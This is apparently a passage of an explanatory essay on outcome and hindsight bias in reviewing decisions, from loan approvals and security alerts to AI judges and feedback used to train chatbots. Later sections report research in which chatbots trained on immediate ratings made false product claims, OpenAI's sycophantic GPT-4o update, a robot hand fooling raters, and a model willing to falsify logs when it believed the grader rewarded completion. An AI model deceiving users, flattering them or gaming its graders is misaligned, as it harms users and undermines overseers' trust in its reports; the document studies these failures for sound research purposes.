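The benchmark is narrower than these results suggest. Two monitoring rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught slightly more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false escalations. All but five of the attack alerts came from scans for hidden directories or for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. In other settings, many such alerts would be failed attempts that a team could reasonably close.

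Other tests with known answers are much smaller. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used 100 alerts from one public dataset and 35 from another, and OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false positives. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a prototype on six artificial alerts. The prototype caught every threat, and a set of fixed rules caught all but one (75%).

| Source of the alerts | Number of alerts | Share counted as threats | What decides the right answer |
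|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi and Rachman | 74,909 | 50% | Analysts' verdicts |
| Chen and colleagues, later alerts | 600 | 25% | Analysts' verdicts |
| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 | 18% | A staged attack |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 100 and 35 | 50% and 14% | Known attacks in public data |
| Yang and colleagues, for comparison | 14.4 million | 0.01% | Investigations of successful attacks |

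Even if AIDA kept the same error rates at a real centre, a much smaller share of its escalations would be true attacks. In the benchmark, about 95% of the alerts it escalated came from the attack. If 10 of 100,000 alerts came from an attack, AIDA would escalate nearly all 10, plus about 1,170 others, so fewer than 1% of its escalations would be true attacks. That could still be very useful, because analysts would examine about 1,200 alerts instead of 100,000.

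None of these tests takes alerts that an agent closed at a working centre and tracks them until someone learns whether there was a break-in. That would require a great many alerts and a long wait.

### How long intruders stay undetected

Of the 96 attacks at the Illinois centre for which the start and discovery dates are known, the team found 66% on the day they began. Since 2011, it has found nearly all of them that quickly, whereas some earlier ones took more than 300 days to find. Working out what had happened took much longer, with investigations lasting 53 days on average and 253 at most for the 28 attacks since 2016 with suitable records.

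The most recent industry figures, given in the first section, are Mandiant's median of 14 days and IBM's mean of 183. IBM's total including containment is 247 days, up from 241 in its 2025 report, which *CORTEX* cites.

A team that wants to use outcomes as labels has to decide how long to wait before treating a closed alert as harmless. If detection times follow an exponential distribution, like the default delays in the earlier loan example, then 95% of the break-ins that anyone ever finds would be found within two months using Mandiant's median, or within 18 months using IBM's mean. Real detection times probably include more very long delays than this distribution predicts. However long the team waits, it will also mislabel closed alerts as harmless when they came from break-ins that nobody ever finds.

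Discovering a break-in also doesn't correct the verdict on an earlier alert unless someone connects the two. At the Illinois centre, the monitoring software saved space by combining many scans into a single alert, which often left out the addresses of the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could recover many of these addresses from detailed connection records, but the centre keeps those records for only two years. If an intrusion is discovered after that, investigators may no longer be able to tell which closed alerts belonged to it.

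## Does knowing the outcome distort a later review?

When investigators do trace a break-in to an alert that an analyst closed, someone usually asks whether the analyst should have caught it. Lenders ask the same question about approved loans that default. Whoever answers has the first reviewer's evidence but also knows the outcome.

### One defaulted loan

Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant who, based on the file, has a 5% chance of default. If a default costs the lender ten times the profit $g$ on a repaid loan, the expected profit is $0.95g-0.5g=0.45g$, so approval is the right decision. The borrower then defaults, and two colleagues review the file.

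The first colleague agrees that the chance of default was 5%, but calls the approval a poor decision because the lender lost money. This is *outcome bias*, since the officer could not have known the result.

The second colleague thinks the warning signs were plain and puts the original chance of default at 15%. A loan with that risk loses $0.65g$ on average, so this colleague also calls the approval a mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but the 15% estimate is too high because of *hindsight bias*, since the risk looks that high only now that the borrower has defaulted.

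A small hindsight bias can reverse a reviewer's verdict. This lender breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%, so a reviewer who remembers the 5% risk as 10% will conclude that the officer should have refused the loan.

The two biases can easily occur together, but they need different remedies. If the officer had written "5%" in the file on the day of the approval, the second colleague could have looked it up. The record would not have helped with the first colleague, who already accepts that figure.

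### The same operation, graded twice

To measure outcome bias alone, researchers have to tell people the probabilities, so that the outcome gives them no reason to revise their estimates. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to grade 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

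Seven pairs of cases differed only in the outcome. On average, a success raised the grade by 0.70 points. Participants graded the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. The effect was largest, at more than a point, when a physician chose between two equally good tests before operating. It disappeared when a physician ordered a useless test before treating a foot infection.

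In their experiments, Baron and Hershey told participants to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The participants they asked agreed that outcomes should not count, but still let outcomes affect the grades they gave.

Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation), was between 0.77 and 1.1, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made the decision. Among people who said outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64, with a wide 95% interval (0.21 to 1.08).

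The original figures for the same case were only 0.21 to 0.53. The two sets of figures aren't on quite the same scale, but the difference in design probably explains part of the gap. Baron and Hershey's students graded both versions, and many said they remembered their first grade and repeated it. A reviewer at a bank sees only the outcome that happened, which is closer to the setup of the newer experiment.

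Professionals show the bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, had 112 anaesthesiologists judge 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a complication. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, from mild and reversible to severe and permanent, or the reverse. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

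Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, these reviewers did not have every relevant probability. They worked from short summaries and could reasonably have suspected that a severe injury was a sign of an error the summary left out. Some of the effect may therefore have come from sensible guessing, but such guesses would still have misled them, because the researchers had invented the injury in half of the versions.

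Not every study of medical judgment finds this bias. In a survey set in primary care, changing the outcome barely affected how people judged the care. The size of the bias among professionals therefore seems to depend on the cases and the setting, so loan reviewers may differ from anaesthesiologists.

A lender could find out by running the same experiment on its own staff. Two groups would grade the same old file, marked "repaid" for one group and "defaulted" for the other. If the bias is as large as in the 2023 replication, about 27 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.4 would require about 98 per group for the same chance. The lender would also have to mislead some of its reviewers during the exercise and tell them afterwards.

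### How large is hindsight bias?

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe the study, participants read about a situation, learned how it ended, and then estimated how probable the ending would have seemed to people who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who really didn't know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts participants considered relevant. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a borrower defaulted may notice a recent job change in the file and overlook five years of punctual payments.

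Many experiments followed. A 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, found an average correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, which is a $d$ of about 0.35 with groups of equal size. A second meta-analysis in 2004 found a $d$ of 0.39.

A 2021 study reproduced Fischhoff's result. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) also found the bias, both in comparisons of people's judgments with their own earlier ones and in comparisons between different groups.

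The table converts these figures into the chance that two random people, one from each group, differ in the expected direction. With no bias, the chance would be 50%.

| Evidence | Bias | $d$ | Chance of the expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 meta-analysis | Hindsight | about 0.35 | 60% |
| 2004 meta-analysis | Hindsight | 0.39 | 61% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Outcome | 0.77 to 1.1 | 71% to 78% |

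Hindsight bias therefore looks real but small to moderate on average, and weaker than the outcome bias in the heart operation case. The older averages may be too high because journals have tended to prefer positive results.

A small bias can still matter to a lender. Suppose reviewers' estimates of the risk on a particular loan have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A $d$ of 0.39 would raise the average estimate from 5% to about 9%, almost exactly this lender's break-even rate. If the true effect is only 0.1, the average would rise to 6%, which would reverse few verdicts.

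Hindsight also affects blame. If two equally drunk people drive home and only one hits a pedestrian, most people judge that driver more harshly. Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants to find out why (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). After a harmful outcome, people thought harm had been more probable, and they therefore considered the person more negligent and more to blame. Similarly, a default could lower a manager's opinion of a loan officer, even if the manager sincerely tries to judge only the officer's care.

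### When the result is fair evidence

A manager might reply that outcomes do reveal something about the people who make decisions. Suppose a loan officer is equally likely to be careful, with a default rate of 5%, or careless, with a rate of 15%. After one default,

$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{default})=\frac{0.5\times0.15}{0.5\times0.15+0.5\times0.05}=75\%$$

A manager who knows nothing else about the officer is right to become more suspicious, but the manager usually also knows how the officer's other loans turned out.

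| Finished loans | Defaults | Chance that the officer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 27% |
| 20 | 3 | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 15 | 99.9% |

One default in 20 loans is a reason to think the officer is careful. A review that starts when a loan defaults can miss this, because nobody opens the other 19 files. The table's figures also hold only if the officer's applicants were no riskier than other officers' and the loans default independently. A recession could cause many loans to default at once and make every officer look careless.

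The argument changes when the reviewer has the whole file. The file shows whether the officer checked the applicant's income, noticed the missed payments and followed the lender's rules. If it contains everything the officer knew, the borrower is equally likely to default whichever kind of officer signed the approval:

$$P(\text{default}\mid\text{file, careful})=P(\text{default}\mid\text{file, careless})$$

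The default then gives the reviewer no further information about how good that decision was. A reviewer who couldn't tell from the file whether the decision was careful or careless should still be undecided after learning of the default.

Real files fall somewhere in between. Baron and Hershey use the term *actor information* for facts that only the decision-maker had, and they accept that a bad outcome can be a fair clue to those facts. For example, an officer may have heard in an interview that the applicant was about to lose their job and left it out of the file. The outcome is a more useful clue when decision-makers have a reason to hide what they knew.

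A default can also justify a closer look, but the lender has to look equally closely at loans that were repaid. Of the 700 approved applicants in the first section, 35 default. If one file in five lacks a document, whether or not the loan is repaid, a team that opens only the defaulted files will find seven with missing documents and may conclude that poor paperwork causes defaults. It will miss the 133 repaid loans that also have missing documents.

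Outcomes can also improve the lender's estimates for future decisions. If the 5% estimate came from 100 similar loans with five defaults, another default raises the rate to six in 101, or 5.9%. That is a reason to be slightly more cautious with the next applicant. It doesn't make the earlier approval a worse decision, because the officer couldn't have known the loan would default.

For a security team, this means keeping two records of the same alert, one for its label and one for the analyst's decision. If an alert closed as "harmless" turns out to have come from an intruder, a model that learns to detect attacks should get the corrected label. The analyst's decision should still be judged on the evidence available at the time. Marking down an analyst at the Illinois centre for closing the five scan alerts that preceded the database break-in would only encourage colleagues to escalate every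 scan.

Nobes (2023) found that people blame someone more for an accident with a worse outcome mainly because they judge that person to have been more negligent, but that they usually reserve severe punishment for cases with both negligence and a bad outcome. Nobes leaves open whether the judgments of negligence reflect hindsight bias or a more rational updating of beliefs. Baron and Hershey think it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is hard to know what someone knew. A bank may therefore have reasons to tie loan officers' bonuses to repayments, but such a bonus is a poor measure of how well an officer judged any particular loan.

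### What helps a human reviewer

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome. Most would probably agree with that instruction, but the evidence suggests that agreeing isn't enough to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey's students had such a reminder and still showed the bias. The people in the 2023 replication who already believed that outcomes should not count also showed it.

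Asking reviewers to reconstruct the earlier view works a little better, at least in some experiments. Fischhoff's participants tried to imagine not knowing the outcome and failed. But when Salmen and colleagues asked people to judge first with the outcome in mind and then from foresight, people gave lower probabilities the second time, so an estimate made after learning the outcome can still change. The lower estimate may still be too high, though, and reviewers can't tell by introspection whether it is.

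The difference between people's judgments of bad and neutral outcomes also shrinks greatly when the same participants judge both versions, as *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) notes. A lender could use this by asking reviewers to grade each file twice, once as if the borrower had defaulted and once as if they had repaid. This would show reviewers that their two grades ought to match, but it might also just teach them to copy their first grade, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did.

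Recording a probability before the outcome is known preserves the original estimate, but in one of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments it did not stop people from changing their estimates after they learned the outcome. Participants first estimated how likely harm was, and the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers then told one group that harm had occurred and the other that nothing had happened. Minutes after their first estimates, the groups differed on how probable the harm had been, and on negligence, blame and punishment, with every $d$ above 0.46.

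The recorded number is still useful as long as the lender uses it directly instead of asking the reviewer for a new one. It also lets the lender check an officer's estimates in bulk, without anyone reinterpreting individual files. If the officer gave 700 approved loans a 5% chance of default each, about 35 should default. If more than about 46 do, the estimates were probably too low or conditions had changed.

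Hiding the outcome from the second reviewer is the only one of these remedies that deals with both biases, because people can't be swayed by something they don't know. But the outcome is hard to keep hidden. If a lender sends only defaulted loans for review, the reviewers will soon work out that every loan defaulted. If it mixes the 35 defaults with 35 repaid loans, reviewers who know the mix still know that half of the borrowers defaulted, compared with 5% of all approved borrowers. Adding 315 repaid loans instead lowers the share to 10%, but the lender then has to pay for 350 reviews.

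The file itself can also reveal the outcome. A loan record may include later notes from the collections department, or a summary written after the borrower stopped paying. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined this problem in tests that ask AI models to diagnose patients. Many such tests take their case descriptions from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Diagnosis was much easier from these descriptions than from texts reconstructed from what was known when the patient arrived. The paper treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the two kinds of text can differ in other ways. A lender needs a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the decision, because other text can reveal the outcome even after the line stating it is removed.

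Blind review discards outcomes even where they would be fair evidence. A lender can avoid this by reviewing in two stages. The second reviewer grades the decision from the original file and submits the grade, then learns the outcome and looks for facts that the file lacked. The lender keeps both assessments but uses the first to grade the officer. Kneer and Skoczeń's result is a good reason not to let the reviewer revise the first grade after seeing the outcome.

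### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use AI models for this kind of second review, and the models have learned from a great deal of human writing about mistakes. Almeida and colleagues repeated Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment with four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Each model estimated the probability of harm, then saw its own answer together with the outcome and judged the person involved. According to the summary in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the effects of knowing the outcome were much larger in the models than in people. *Lessons from Luck* also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which models' judgments shifted towards hindsight when the models could see a patient's complete medical timeline.

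Some current models slightly reverse this pattern. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described 90 everyday situations to six model configurations and asked how likely certain outcomes were. Some versions of the prompt first gave the outcome, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. Jhang formally tested four configurations for hindsight bias: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high setting. All four gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome than when they didn't.

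The instruction accounts for part of this. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's at the high setting were 0.9 points higher. Telling a model to ignore the outcome can therefore change its estimates, but the model may overcorrect instead of returning to the view it would have had in advance. An AI reviewer that overcorrected this way would be too forgiving of officers whose loans defaulted.

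The answers also depended on their format. When Jhang asked Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, the measured shift changed by about four points, more than the instruction had changed it. The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. None of them involved grading anyone's decision, so the experiment is better evidence about hindsight bias than about outcome bias.

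Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closer to a review of past decisions. Some AI agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next one, and Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck gets into these lessons. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could choose between two tools. The better one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Then:

1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the researcher decided whether it succeeded or failed.
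2. A language model read the run and wrote a lesson from it.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the full record of both tools, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs. One more failure lowers its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other tool's rate is 60%, so the agent has no good reason to switch. After a chance failure of the better tool, models that had read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, averaged over 11 models, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson added no information about the tools, since the model already had the full record.

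Some of these switches were defensible. Half of the tasks did not state that failures were independent one-off events, so it was reasonable to suspect that the failed tool might still be broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and about 4 points in the half that did state it.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again only 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the instructions for writing lessons differed between failures and successes. After a failure, the model had to think about why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which presumes that something was wrong with the decision. Many incident review forms include the same instruction. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation separately.

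Two changes to the instructions reduced wrong choices on average. One told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, which lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%.

| Model | Original instruction | "Judge the decision" | Neutral instruction |
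|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The table covers the six models with a clear effect. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a failure of the better one, even with the original instruction. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". The strongest models may therefore need little help with a problem this simple. But the experiment stated each option's success rate, which a loan file does not, and it included no failures that signalled a real fault. An instruction that stops a model from overreacting to bad luck might also stop it from noticing that a tool has broken.

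Warnings have been less effective against a related influence, the first reviewer's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied AI judges that could see an earlier score for the work they were grading. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence, although the paper tested these remedies on only one combination of model and task. A lender that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the original verdict as well as the outcome.

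Making the judge commit to its evidence before scoring may also help. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave AI judges two summaries of a document with true, false or meaningless labels about who had written them. The labels swayed the judges' choices and explanations. The judges became much more consistent when they had to write notes with quotations from the source, then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not edit. A loan reviewer could similarly list the strengths and weaknesses of a file before learning the outcome, but Tapwal and colleagues tested the procedure only with authorship labels.

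Withholding the information altogether is easier with a model than with a person. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could send a question to a fresh copy of themselves and leave out a person's race and gender, which might bias the answer. Consulting the copy removed the bias. But when told to disregard race and gender, or to say what they would have decided without knowing them, the models consulted the copy in only 8% to 35% of cases. A lender can use ordinary software to remove the outcome before the model sees the file, so the choice isn't left to the model.

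The lender can also measure an AI judge's outcome bias directly by submitting each file twice, changing only whether it says "repaid" or "defaulted". A new session of the model has no record of the first version, which a human reviewer would remember. However, the model may have information about the real outcome from its training data. This is unlikely for a private loan but possible for a widely reported break-in, and removing the result from the file would not remove it from the model.

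## What does a model learn from approvals given before the consequences?

Hiding the outcome helps a reviewer grade an old decision fairly. But a developer who trains an AI model on ratings wants the ratings to reflect the consequences of the model's answers. A rater who can't see those consequences has to predict them, often relying mainly on the answer itself.

*Foresight feedback* is a rating given before anyone has seen the consequences, and *hindsight feedback* is one given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

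### How a wrong prediction becomes a target

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K TV, but none of the three TVs in a shop has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest TV has 8K, and the shopper buys it, which is worth −1. A rater who believes the claim expects a good purchase, worth perhaps 0.9. Under the preference formula in the first section, this rater picks the false answer with probability $\sigma(0.9)$, or 71%. If the rater had seen the TV's real specifications, the probability would be $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

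Training can turn this moderate preference into a strong habit. If $\pi_0$ is the chatbot's original distribution of answers and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from it, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.2$, if a false claim accounted for 5% of the original answers, training on the first rater's preferences would raise its share to 83%, and training on the better-informed rater's preferences would lower it to 0.04%.

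More raters wouldn't fix this, because their mistakes depend on what the chatbot writes, and training favours the answers that raters overrate most. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

There is some evidence that raters rely on predictions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will probably turn out. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that raters' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs.

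### Shopping advice with and without hindsight

In *RLHS* (short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the problem on chatbots that advise shoppers. They published the final version in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology.

Each scenario had three products of one kind, such as TVs or laptops, with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, some of which were unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one essential requirement and, in some scenarios, also wanted the lowest price. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop with the better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

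In the foresight version, the simulated customer chose between the shops straight after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", the customer got full information about the outcome.

The researchers compared satisfaction to a measure they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest cost $800 scored 0.8.

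The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a training method that repeatedly generates new answers and scores them with a reward model, while DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
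| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that failed their requirement, because only those purchases score below zero. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it keeps searching for answers that the reward model scores highly.

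Hindsight lowered satisfaction and raised true utility to 0.18. That is still far below 1, although customers can't score above 0 when no product suits them.

In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest TV that could play 3D films. Two TVs could, at $1,807 and $1,475. The product data didn't show whether a third, at $953, could too. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said all three could, and the customer bought the $953 one. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the third TV's 3D support wasn't specified, and the customer bought the $1,475 one.

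Partial hindsight shows the outcome only for the product the customer buys, a gap that resembles selective labels. Another customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome would not have shown that $180 was wasted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this training may still reward a chatbot for hiding information about the products that the customer doesn't buy.

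### What the chatbots started to claim

A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what models trained this way tell customers. It used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

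| Information given to the chatbot | Before training on immediate ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three versions were equally common, 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before training were about products known to have the feature. That share fell to 39% after training, so a customer learned much less from hearing "yes".

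The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. Training changed these beliefs less than it changed what the model told customers, and mostly weakened the link between the two. Giving such a model better product data might therefore help little.

### Did real people react the same way?

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half received answers from a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half from one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

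| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differ by 0.05 points, well within chance, so a company comparing them on immediate satisfaction would have found no meaningful difference. First ratings still correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. In the first section's terms, training on the verdicts had removed their oversight signal.

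The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and there were only ten shopping scenarios. The chatbots had learned from a simulated customer's preferences rather than people's. To check the simulation, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But a simulation that agreed with the majority on only 75% of scenarios would have about a 6% chance of matching the majority in all ten.

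The researchers repeated the training for chatbots that recommend restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility. These tests used the same format of three options and eight features, so they don't show how the method would work on very different tasks.

The training also had some effect on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after shopping training with immediate feedback, and 58% after shopping training with hindsight feedback. On the TrustLLM benchmark's tests for made-up content, the average score went from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate feedback and to 0.50 with hindsight feedback.

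### How good does the simulator have to be?

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world (such as whether the TV has 8K), and $U(s,z)$ the value the customer can expect from acting on $z$ in that world. Liang and colleagues define

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim P^W}[U(s,z)]$$

The two formulas differ only in the probabilities they assign to states of the world. The first uses the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced, and the second uses the simulator's probabilities $P^W$. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the simulator about the product.

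Their theorem concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$. If the true difference in value between two answers is $\Delta$, the probability that the rater prefers the first is between $\sigma(k(\Delta-\varepsilon_N))$ and $\sigma(k(\Delta+\varepsilon_N))$, where $k$ measures how consistently the rater picks the better answer and

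$$\varepsilon_N=\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

As $N$ grows, $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks towards zero and the ratings approach those of someone who could see the whole future, but this can take a long time. If each month counts 1% less than the one before, $\varepsilon_N$ halves only every 69 months. For a fixed-term loan, a rater doesn't need to see past the end of the term, but one who saw only the first three months would still miss most defaults.

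The theorem limits the error from stopping too early, but not the error from a simulator that predicts the wrong events, which is the main objection to the method. The researchers argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for making them worse. They also tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B. True utility after PPO training was 0.12 with the weaker simulator and 0.18 with the stronger one, both much better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. They expect the method to improve as AI models get better at predicting consequences, though they accept that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of events.

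Using a simulator deals with deception better than with error. A chatbot can't deceive the simulator, but training can still reward it for steering customers towards choices that the simulator wrongly rates as good. The shopping simulator could make few such mistakes because a table already listed whether each product had each feature.

A lender has no such table and would have to simulate defaults with a model fitted to past loans. Suppose it used three-month-old loans, which had shown only 39% of their eventual defaults, and forgot to correct for their age. Applicants with a true default rate of 12% would then default in only 4.7% of the simulations. A lender that breaks even at a 9.1% default rate would train its model to approve these applicants when it should refuse them.

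The simulation of a person can be wrong too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable but lack the information needed to reproduce their behaviour. Its method simulates a conversation from the description, compares it with the real one, and revises the description to fix the differences. A lender could similarly check simulated borrowers against real ones, but only for people it had lent to.

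### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

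The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

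Foresight feedback also affected the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. At the time, it had no test specifically for sycophancy.

This is evidence from a product with 500 million weekly users, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no figures for how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Its account is consistent with the mechanism in the shopping study, but doesn't prove that the same thing happened.

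OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." Asking people later should help if they have discovered the consequences by then, but it helps less if they never do, as when a user follows bad advice and blames the result on luck.

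More training may make a model's honesty depend more on what its graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late versions of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The researchers made some copies of each version believe that the grader rewarded completing tasks while company leaders wanted honesty. They made other copies believe that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted completed tasks. These beliefs made little difference to the early version. The late version was much more willing to break a promise or falsify a log when it believed that the grader rewarded completion.

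### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about the past. In a 2017 example, raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, which looked the same on screen as grasping it.

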